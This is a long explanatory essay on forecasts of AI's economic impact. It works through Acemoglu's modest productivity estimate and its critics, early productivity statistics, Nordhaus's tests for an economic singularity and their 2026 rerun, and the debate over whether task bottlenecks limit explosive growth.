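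But speed can't be the whole explanation if the formula counts cost savings. Working ten times as fast cuts labor costs by 90%, which raises Acemoglu's figure only to 2.2%. To reach 9.6%, or about 0.9 points a year, every exposed task must also be worth automating, not just the 23% from the computer vision study. The share worth automating therefore matters at least as much as the speed. The usage data probably also exaggerate the typical speedup, because people use AI for tasks where they expect it to help.

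Other economists have kept the method and changed the assumptions about timing. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) assumes AI will spread about as quickly as the commercial web and cloud computing did, and will affect more occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers three scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the survey of transformative AI and growth mentioned earlier, and Charles Jones helped produce the standard estimate of φ.

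Their modest scenario gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over six years, close to Acemoglu's figure for ten. The substantial scenario gives 3.1%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and people use it for 60% of that work. The TFP gain is then 13.4%, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Economists who take transformative AI seriously thus still include Acemoglu's estimate, but as the low end of a very wide range. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median answers fitted the substantial scenario.

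### When the changes are not small

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula and keeps his figure of 20% of tasks exposed, but extrapolates from experiments with successive models to an average productivity boost of 175%. Multiplying the boost by the share of tasks and by a labor share of 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

A worker whose productivity rises by 175% produces 2.75 times as much per hour, so the labor cost of each unit falls by 64%. If the same formula uses this 64% saving instead of the 175% boost, it gives 7%. The choice makes little difference for small improvements, since a 5% boost cuts costs by 4.8%, but using the 175% boost nearly triples the result. Hulten's theorem doesn't show which version is right, because it applies only to changes small enough that the two versions roughly agree.

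The elasticity of substitution between tasks also starts to matter when cost savings are large. Under Acemoglu's assumptions, output from the same resources rises by 0.67% if tasks can't replace one another and by 0.78% if the elasticity is 2. If half of all tasks became 90% cheaper, the formula would multiply those two numbers and give a gain of 45%. Output would actually rise by 82% if tasks couldn't replace one another, and to five and a half times its original level if the elasticity were 2. The formula is therefore reliable for Acemoglu's own forecast, but it can't describe the full automation that Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu discuss.

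If machines could fully replace people, even a correct forecast that TFP will barely change would be little help in predicting output. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation without new ideas, growth can exceed 30% a year while TFP doesn't rise at all, because the economy keeps buying more AI workers. Acemoglu's framework allows for some extra investment in equipment, but it doesn't let the workforce multiply.

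### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI-driven advances in science, which is the omission that matters most for the funded work. He excluded them because he thought large advances were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. In 2024 he acknowledged that AI might transform the process of science and lead to materials and products nobody could yet imagine, but he didn't expect it to.

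The equation for ideas gives a rough sense of how much this exclusion could matter. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year, φ is −2.1, as in the standard estimate, and AI immediately makes research across the whole economy 10% more productive. After ten years, TFP would be about 0.85% higher than without AI, more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. If new ideas took five years to reach production, the gain would still be nearly 0.5%. With no delay, doubling research productivity would raise TFP by about 8%. These figures are illustrations, and a 10% improvement across all fields is a lot, because AI helps far more with software than with clinical trials. But even on a pessimistic view of how hard ideas are to find, science could matter more than all the cost savings Acemoglu counted.

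The economist Tyler Cowen criticized the ten-year limit within days of the draft's release, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He argued that if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15, the paper would be misleading even if its words were literally defensible. Cowen also found the line between "new science" and ordinary productivity unclear. Better software engineering, which was already happening, could count as either.

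The evidence since then favors Cowen on this point. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI already appears to be speeding up research directly. Their examples are protein research, the development of AI itself, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A theorem about fluids won't raise output soon, and Acemoglu could still be right about the delay. But the claim that AI would make no large contribution to science within the decade is much harder to defend.

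Cowen's broader complaint was that the method ignores new goods. The paper's core model has a single good, which AI makes cheaper to produce. A new product can be worth far more to people than a discount on something they can already buy, because before it existed they couldn't buy it at any price. Cowen's example was chatbots that people talk to for fun. The estimate is small because it assumes that AI won't do anything new, and Cowen objected that Acemoglu never argues that the gains from new goods will be small.

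Acemoglu gave reasons for leaving out new tasks, which have a large role in his work on labor. New tasks are hard to measure, and the exposure studies he relied on don't cover them. He also thought the industry was focused on automation and on making money from search and advertising, and that better uses might require new institutions and regulations. Some new products could also do harm. In one illustration based on studies of social media, manipulative products raise GDP by 2% while leaving people 0.72% worse off.

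These are reasons to be uncertain about the sign and size of the effect, but they don't support a best guess of zero. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American firms, suggests that the productivity gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, more than from cost cutting. If that pattern holds, Acemoglu's method measures the smaller part of the effect.

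The estimate also gives almost no weight to tasks that machines already do, such as managing inventories or checking product quality. Acemoglu thought generative AI, which produces text and images, affects quite different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. This separation is hard to defend, because engineers also use the type of neural network behind chatbots to train robots, steer cars and detect credit card fraud. Improving production that was already mechanized accounted for much of the growth that followed electricity and cheap steel.

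Finally, Cowen argued that AI would drive the least productive firms out of business, as international trade does, and so leave a larger share of production to better ones. In response to a similar suggestion about displaced workers, Acemoglu said that such reallocations usually bring only small benefits. That is correct under Hulten's theorem if workers and capital are already close to where they are most useful. But Cowen had in mind unproductive firms that manage to survive. Moving workers out of those firms can bring substantial gains, so the importance of his objection depends on how inefficient the economy is to begin with.

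Acemoglu told MIT that he had tried to be transparent about what he included, and that people could reasonably object either to his exclusions or to his numbers. Cowen objected to the exclusions, and Aghion and Bunel objected to the numbers.

### Acemoglu's view in 2025 and 2026

AI improved a great deal after the 2024 draft, but Acemoglu's forecast hardly changed. In February 2026 he appeared on an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast episode titled "AI Is Not Improving Productivity". In April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he gave Lichtenberg nearly the same figures as before: a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with businesses profitably automating around 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate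 Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

He said in the same interview that most studies of AI and productivity look at easy, well-defined tasks that aren't typical of the economy. Automation raises productivity only if machines do the work much more cheaply or much better than people, and the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out a small improvement. This is a fair warning about experiments that measure how quickly someone writes a memo, but it doesn't explain why the share of tasks should stay at 5% when the models can do far more kinds of work than they could in 2023.

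By October Acemoglu was describing the technology more favorably. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints a debate in which he wrote that current models had impressive capabilities and agreed that AI was potentially very important and transformative. He worried that the companies were building "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. These remarks are compatible with a small gain over ten years, but they make it harder to argue that Acemoglu thinks AI will never be important.

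The main funded works hardly engaged with his estimate. Four of the five appeared before the draft, so they could not have responded to it. *GATE* came out almost a year later. Its simulation calculates how much of the economy AI automates as the technology develops, whereas Acemoglu fixes that share in advance. *GATE* therefore offers an alternative to his approach but doesn't show which of his inputs is wrong. The detailed comparisons came from elsewhere, including Acemoglu's own research center, whose online tool lets visitors replace his numbers with their own.

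### What the economic data show so far

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary by survey. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. Around the same time, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions and found that 69% of firms used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of firms in each survey, since large companies are more likely to have at least one department that uses AI.

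The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of the share of tasks done with it. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If 69% of firms used AI for 5% of their work, it would reach about 3.5% of tasks, less than the 4.6% Acemoglu expected after ten years. If they used it for 20% of their work, it would reach about 14%. None of these surveys is precise enough to show which figure is closer.

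Savings on individual tasks also don't translate directly into gains for firms and workers. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues perceived larger improvements than their firms' figures showed. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative data in which chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. The Danish data support Acemoglu's caution, although earnings and hours are an indirect test of productivity. A worker who finishes a report early may use the time to do better work or take a longer break, without any change in pay or contracted hours.

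Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that U.S. output per hour has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But a small group of industries accounts for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, yet AI adoption explains little of the overall shift. Carollo and colleagues also attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI, though they expect generative AI to have large and lasting effects later.

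Measured productivity growth can also depend on the measure used. In the fourth quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8%. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively in good times. By that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year. Some of the difference comes from comparing one quarter with a full year, but both rates are well below the roughly 3% a year at which output per hour grew during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

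The economist Alex Imas reads the data more favorably. Imas's running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first concluded that the gains in studies of individual workers had not reached the national statistics. After a large upward revision to those statistics, Imas wrote in March 2026 that they were beginning to show signs of AI. A Federal Reserve note from July 2026 still found only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, despite the excitement in financial markets.

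The Federal Reserve economists have the stronger argument for now, because they looked at which industries were growing and when the growth began. The national total alone can't show why it rose. Their finding doesn't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, though, because an extra 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to see in statistics that move by whole percentage points from one quarter to the next. The same data would fit an AI contribution of zero, or one several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate. But they are evidence against AI already adding two or three percentage points a year across the economy, since such a large effect would be hard to miss.

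Output per hour can also rise without a rise in TFP. Building data centers gives the economy more capital per worker, which can raise output per hour even if nobody uses that capital more efficiently. Other effects lower measured productivity. Acemoglu himself stresses that firms bear the costs of reorganizing, training staff and making other investments before a new technology pays off. Official output also misses most of what people gain from free chatbots. And the record covers only the first few years of a ten-year forecast, when a technology that spreads gradually would have had the least effect.

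### Two claims about different periods

Acemoglu's estimate and the funded work on explosive growth can both be right. He forecast the economic effect over ten years of AI with roughly 2024 abilities. Davidson asked what would happen if AI could replace human workers before 2100. If AI raises TFP by 0.66% by 2034, and machines that can do almost any job arrive in 2060, Acemoglu's forecast will have been correct and growth could still exceed 30% a year in the 2060s. A slow decade would therefore not be evidence against the growth models' claim about what happens once AI can replace workers. Those models also give no reason to expect large gains from chatbots that help with 5% of tasks.

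Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Davidson starts from a similar assumption, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. Acemoglu therefore disagrees with them partly about when such AI will come, and he was skeptical that it was near.

The two views are harder to combine than they were in 2021, however, because human-level AI is now expected earlier. If it arrives in the early 2030s, it will fall within Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period, and his estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks by 2034 would almost certainly be too low. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with 15% growth by 2030, is incompatible with his estimate.

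People who expect very capable AI soon may still expect modest growth for a while. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their forecast is far above Acemoglu's and far below explosive growth. It depends on how slowly new capabilities turn into output, which can't be determined from a count of automated tasks or the date of AGI.

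## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Decades of ordinary growth don't rule out a later acceleration, but economic statistics might show signs of one before it arrives. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, tried to identify those signs. In his 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he defined "singularity" as a boundary after which progress in computing and AI makes growth rise sharply. In practice he dated it to the year when growth passes 20%, somewhat below the 30% that counts as explosive growth. He checked American data up to about 2014 and concluded that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus (2017) replaced some of the tests, and Nordhaus (2021) is the final version, published in an economics journal under the same title.

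### Whether information can replace other inputs

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus pointed out that this needn't make the whole economy grow faster, because people still need food, and factories need workers, energy and materials as well as information. The effect on growth depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above or below 1.

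The substitution could happen on the demand side, through what consumers buy. Suppose an economy produces only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises by 10% a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of their spending grows, and growth in total consumption approaches 10% a year. If it is below 1, the share spent on handicrafts grows instead, and growth in total consumption approaches zero. Economists call this pessimistic case Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

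These shifts can be very slow. At an elasticity of 1.25, spending on information rises by only 2.5% a year relative to spending on handicrafts. Computers made up about 2% of American consumption in 2000, so their share would have reached 2.6% a decade later, which is close to what happened. This shift adds only 0.06 percentage points to consumption growth. The demand side also can't produce a true singularity, because even if people bought only information, their consumption would grow by at most 10% a year.

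The supply side has no such ceiling, because computers and software help to produce more computers and software. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, information capital (K) and labor (L), with everything else lumped into labor. All technical progress (A) makes the capital more productive:

Y = F(A × K, L)

If the workforce stays constant, output grows at the rate

capital's share of income × (growth of A + growth of K)

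With an elasticity of 1, capital's share stays constant. If that share is 30% and capital improves by 10% a year, growth settles at about 4.3%. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share shrinks toward zero and growth fades. With an elasticity above 1, the share rises toward 100% and output becomes proportional to A × K. Growth then rises without limit, because machines make more machines and each generation is better than the last.

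This is an exogenous growth model. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation that leaves out new ideas, it produces extreme growth from replacing labor alone.

### The simulation

Nordhaus found this result so surprising that he ran a numerical example to check that it wasn't a mistake or thousands of years away. In the example, labor stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80. Capital ends up with almost all income, but total income is so large that labor's tiny share still makes workers rich. If capital grows or improves more slowly, the singularity still comes, but much later.

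In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. This follows from the formula above: if the stock of machines grows by 15% a year and the machines improve by 10% a year, output grows by 80% of the combined 25%, which is 20%. Nordhaus used the 80% mark to estimate from current trends when the acceleration would come.

### The tests and their results

The table combines the tests from the 2015 and 2017 versions. All the data are for the United States.

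| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Version | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with fast-falling prices | Both | 89 spending categories since 1929 | No. Shifts in spending slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year |
| Productivity growth rises | Both | TFP, 1890–2014 | No. It peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Both | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Yes, by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
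| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | 2015 | Capital prices, 1960–2012 | No. The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Both | Quality-adjusted capital since 1960 | No. The ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Both | Value of private capital since 1960 | Yes, but slowly |
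| Wages grow faster | 2015 | Pay per hour, 1960–2013 | No. Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |
| The elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | 2017 | Private business, 1948–2014 | Unclear. Estimates run from 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use computers | 2017 | Detailed industries, 1987–2014 | No broad acceleration |

Only the two share tests are positive, and both put the singularity far away. If capital's share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus called such projections primitive. The date may also be too early, because K in the model is only information capital, while the data count all income that doesn't go to labor, including income from housing. Some economists suspect that housing or mismeasurement explains much of the recent rise.

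Capital's share of income is also only a proxy for the number the model needs, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor* gives bounds for this number as low as 0.11–0.26 when housing is excluded or intellectual property isn't counted as capital. Capital's measured share of income was about 0.4 in 2015.

Information capital is even further from dominating the economy. In Nordhaus's figures, information-processing equipment and intellectual property together were 4.6% of private capital in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. This share would reach 80% around 2150 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, but would take more than 600 years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year. Nordhaus said only that it would take over a century, which is about as much as the data can support.

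The elasticity matters most in theory, but the evidence on it is the least conclusive. When capital per worker and capital's share of income rise together, machines may be replacing workers easily, or technology may be changing in capital's favor. Nordhaus estimated an elasticity slightly above 1 when he assumed no such bias in technology, but well below 1 when he allowed for a steady bias. Earlier studies disagree in the same way. His 2000–2015 estimate for computers and communications equipment was only 0.6, although software and research stayed above 1.

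Nordhaus added the last test in the table in response to a claim by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline will appear to carry more passengers with the same inputs, so its measured TFP will rise. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, many industries should have had such a rise. Productivity grew by 8% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing, but no other industry came close.

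This test can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, whose purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that underestimating productivity growth in these products by 10% a year would throw off total productivity growth by only 0.025 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%). An error of that size would be a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–2014, which is enough to matter for the debate about slow productivity growth but far too small to hide an approaching singularity.

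### How Hanson and Davidson used the results

The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model also has machines replacing labor, responded to the 2015 paper in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that the data contradicted four of the paper's six supply-side predictions and that the best estimates put the elasticity between capital and labor below 1. He said the paper's model was far from the only possible model of a singularity but set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

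Davidson's 2021 report, the most relevant funded work, took Nordhaus's results seriously. It cites Nordhaus's 2021 article but seems to describe an older set of tests. The report counts seven tests, of which five are negative and two point to explosive growth around 2100. Nordhaus's 2015 paper also has seven, one on the demand side and six on the supply side. The report's list of variables includes wages and the price of capital, which Nordhaus had dropped from his tests by 2017. The 2017 revision has six tests, four of them negative or ambiguous, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* attributes the same six to the 2021 article. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because the same two tests are positive in both sets.

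Davidson concluded that the results made explosive growth by 2040 less likely but did not significantly change its probability for 2050–2100. Davidson expected signs of an acceleration to appear first in the economic value of machine learning, then in statistics on information technology, then in economy-wide measures such as capital's share, and finally in GDP. Nordhaus had no data on machine learning specifically, so all his tests could have missed an early acceleration there.

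### How much warning to expect

Nordhaus was confident that an economy in which capital takes all the income was far off and would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. Those signals appear in his simulation because the elasticity and the pace of improvement stay constant, so capital's share has to climb for decades before growth takes off.

The length of the warning depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, and effective capital per worker (AK/L) grows by 15% a year. In a model like Nordhaus's, capital's share would take about 64 years to reach 80% with an elasticity of 1.25, but about 26 years with an elasticity of 2. Both periods would be shorter in the full simulation, because capital grows faster as output accelerates.

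The elasticity could also change suddenly. Nordhaus gives the example of nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", people who could add long columns of figures in their heads. They were in great demand until calculating machines arrived around 1900 and made them unnecessary. Data on how businesses combined clerks and equipment in 1880 would not have shown that this would happen. He also observes that labor productivity doubles when a plane goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Statistics that covered only the first change would give little indication of the second.

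The growth models in the funded work are about the second kind of change, and they don't require capital's share to rise steadily beforehand. Nordhaus's data, which end eight years before ChatGPT came out, show that the computers of 1960–2014 were not leading to a singularity on their own. The data contain almost no information about when a machine might be able to do most jobs.

Davidson was therefore right to leave the probability for 2050–2100 almost unchanged. Lowering the probability for 2040 was also reasonable, since the tests are good evidence against a gradual acceleration that had already started by 2014, though much weaker evidence against a sudden one. Davidson also described 2040 as three decades after the latest data, but the gap is about 26 years. The case for a large reduction has weakened since 2021 because forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner, which makes the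 possibility of a sudden acceleration more important.

Even a sudden acceleration would probably show some early signs. Companies have to buy the chips that AI workers run on before those workers can produce anything, so investment in information capital should rise before output does. This makes the investment test more useful as a warning than productivity or wages.

### The 2026 rerun

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now updates twelve indicators every month. It kept three of Nordhaus's tests, on productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and added others on interest rates, energy use and supply chains. As of July 1, 2026, it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and it saw no decisive evidence overall.

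The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to software and research as a share of business capital. These are close to the tests that came out positive for Nordhaus. But the label "strong" exaggerates what has changed, because the lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the indicator's earlier trend had stopped in 2010. A share that has risen steadily since the 1990s can therefore count as strong evidence without rising any faster than before. The lab notes that both shares are continuing their historical upward trends, which supports Nordhaus's finding with another decade of data but doesn't indicate acceleration.

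If all the trends had stopped in 2010, about two or three of the twelve indicators would still receive a mild or strong rating by chance. Six did, but three of those measure information capital in overlapping ways. One of the three, the share of capital made up of computers and other information-processing equipment, is more interesting than its "mild" rating suggests. Nordhaus was surprised to find that this equipment had become a smaller share of private capital. The lab measures it as a share of business equipment, and that share has recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. One would expect such a reversal early in an AI investment boom, although it only returns the share to its earlier level.

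The new indicator closest to the mechanism in the growth models measures capital's share of spending across a product's whole supply chain. When people buy electronics, some of the money goes to workers and some to the owners of capital, both at the manufacturer and at its suppliers. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without paid human work. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century, so production has not yet moved closer to running without people.

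The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It found the elasticity hard to estimate consistently, and it had no regular source for productivity gains that official statistics miss. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio rises as the singularity approaches if a machine that is twice as good counts as two machines in the statistics, but eventually falls if it counts as one. Nordhaus used official data that adjust for quality, so the reliability of his negative result depends on those adjustments.

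The lab also disagrees with Nordhaus's claim that interest rates would fall to zero. It expects them to rise, because machines would earn more and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The lab's view fits Nordhaus's equations better, since the output of each machine keeps growing. Real interest rates are currently somewhat high, which the lab counts as mild evidence that an acceleration is approaching.

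### Near and possible

Nordhaus tested whether an acceleration was close, while Davidson mainly asked whether advanced AI could cause one by 2100. Negative tests in 2014 don't rule out a yes to Davidson's question, because no machine at that time could replace most workers. Positive tests wouldn't have settled the question either, since capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to computers.

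Nordhaus's theory, unlike his data, supports the funded work. Nordhaus, a prominent economist with no stake in AI forecasts, took a standard growth model, assumed that machines could replace labor easily enough, and got unlimited growth. He didn't think physical limits necessarily ruled this out, since the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. He doubted that AI would come to cover all human activities, including reading bedtime stories to children, but treated the question as open. In the 1960s the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not accelerate much. Nordhaus thought that if computers did become that capable, Simon was probably wrong about productivity.

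## The bottleneck objection

Many growth economists doubt that machines could replace labor as easily as Nordhaus's result requires, because people want a mix of goods and services, and some may stay hard to produce however good AI becomes at producing the rest. This problem is a version of Baumol's cost disease, the pessimistic case in Nordhaus's model.

### Corn, computers and weak links

Open Philanthropy commissioned Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, to review Davidson's 2021 report, and he raised this objection in his review. His example was an Illinois farmer who, in 2018, used a single machine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Agriculture was once about half the economy. Machines made food so cheap that farming shrank to a couple of percent of GDP, so even a record harvest now hardly affects the total.

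Jones saw the same pattern in computing. The number of calculations a dollar could buy had grown by more than 30% a year for decades, while American productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. Services such as electricity, trips across town and treatment for a broken arm had improved far more slowly and came to take up more of the economy. Jones expected that unless AI could do everything, the tasks it couldn't do would limit its effect on growth, as had happened with the harvester.

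He had already worked out the theory with two colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones). The paper describes GDP as a combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines do some tasks and people do the others. The paper calls the tasks "weak links" because total output depends on the ones that produce least.

The automated part of the economy grows whenever machines take over another task. But as machines multiply, the things they make get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up with almost nothing left to do, yet growth stays steady and labor still earns about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks that need people are essential and scarce. This could explain why growth rates and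 labor's share of income stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation. Likewise, if some steps in making a discovery need people, automating the others may not cause an explosion.

### A fourfold rise or a 50% rise

Davidson replied to Jones that growth could be very fast before the bottlenecks began to limit it. He argued that AI systems as capable as the best human experts could give everyone as much tutoring, medical advice and programming as they wanted, without much new infrastructure. Jones saw no reason to expect such a delay, since prices fall as soon as supply rises. He calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the same calculation and found that output would quadruple.

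Both were using a formula of this kind:

Y = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the amount done of each task, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When tasks are hard to replace, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero as X becomes infinite. Output then depends only on the tasks that aren't automated. If half of the tasks become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of 0.5^(1/ρ). The table gives the result for several elasticities.

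| Elasticity | ρ | Output if half of tasks become infinitely productive | Years of 30% growth needed to reach it | Output if 95% of tasks do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.26 times | 0.9 | 2.7 times |
| 0.30 | −2.33 | 1.35 times | 1.1 | 3.6 times |
| 0.37 | −1.71 | 1.5 times | 1.5 | 5.8 times |
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times | 2.6 | 20 times |
| 0.61 | −0.65 | 2.9 times | 4.1 | 100 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times | 5.3 | 400 times |

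Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, which gives the fourfold rise. Jones's 50% figure requires an elasticity of about 0.37, but he described his value only as "the usual bottleneck parameter". If he meant 0.5, a common choice, output should have doubled.

There are at least two ways to get 50% from an elasticity of 0.5. One is to assume that the automated half of tasks accounts for only a third of total costs, since a more general version of the formula uses the tasks' share of costs. The other is to use a shortcut for small sectors from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones (the third author of the weak-link model) and Tonetti. At an elasticity of 0.5, the percentage gain from infinite productivity roughly equals the sector's share of GDP. The shortcut gives 50% for half the economy, but it isn't accurate for a sector that large. Benjamin Jones may have done either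 of these, or used a lower elasticity.

The formula also assumes that the workers AI displaces don't take up other tasks. If people did all the tasks to begin with, and those in the automated half then moved to the other half, output would double again, so Davidson's figure would be eight and Jones's would be three. Output would then at least double, however low the elasticity. Jones's 50% is therefore cautious even for someone who believes in strong bottlenecks.

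The disagreement matters less for a short burst of growth than for a long one. A fourfold rise in output would allow about five years of explosive growth at 30% a year, and a 50% rise would allow about a year and a half, so neither could sustain that rate for decades. Jones found a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible than a permanent change. But the gap widens as AI takes over more tasks. When AI performs 95% of tasks, Davidson's elasticity allows output to rise 400-fold, while Jones's allows a less than sixfold rise.

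Most of the evidence on the elasticity is closer to Jones's view. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, citing a review that put the average elasticity between capital and labor at about that level. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the figures also reflect firms' ability to switch whole tasks from people to machines.

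They also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this decline, because prices would fall by more than quantities rise. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

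These estimates describe how firms and consumers responded to past changes, and people can find new substitutes when they have a strong reason to. Baumol's example was a string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, but a recording lets one performance reach millions of listeners. If half of the economy became almost free, inventors would have a strong incentive to find cheap replacements for the other half. The elasticity over 20 years could therefore be much higher than the one economists measure over a few years.

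### The share of spending on cheap goods

Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, reached a similar conclusion by looking at consumer spending in his review of Davidson's report. Overall productivity growth is an average across products, weighted by spending on each. As in Nordhaus's example of information and handicrafts, people who want some of everything spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever gets cheaper fastest, so the average moves toward the growth rate of the product that improves most slowly.

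Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people initially spend the same amount on each. Overall productivity growth starts at 30%. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the faster-improving product accounts for only about 18% of spending after ten years. Overall growth falls to about 17% by then, and to about 12% after 20 years.

Vollrath therefore thought that explosive growth needed an unbelievable assumption, that AI could improve every product at precisely the same rate. This overstates the requirement, because by his own reasoning growth stays above 30% as long as the slowest important product improves by at least 30% a year, however much faster the others improve. That condition is still very demanding, since it rules out explosive growth from an AI that transforms software and medicine but does little for housing.

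Commenting on Clancy and Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI and growth, Vollrath also argued that people can use higher productivity to save resources instead of producing more. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, the world might grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. That would be very good for the environment but wouldn't raise agricultural output. GDP could still grow if the freed workers and machines produced something else, so the argument holds only to the extent that people prefer to leave the saved resources unused.

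### Whether GATE rules bottlenecks out

Critics have used Vollrath's argument against *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of automation and growth. They say *GATE* excludes Baumol effects by design, because its consumers buy only one good and so cannot shift spending from cheap products to expensive ones.

*GATE* has only one final good, but making it takes many tasks, and the simulation keeps the elasticity of substitution between them below 1 in order to model bottlenecks. The math is the same whether consumers want a balanced mix of products or a single product needs a balanced mix of tasks. Aghion and colleagues switch between "goods" and "tasks" when they discuss the same equation. As long as people still do some of the tasks in *GATE*, those tasks hold back the economy just as the slow products do in Vollrath's example. The objection is therefore wrong about the period before full automation.

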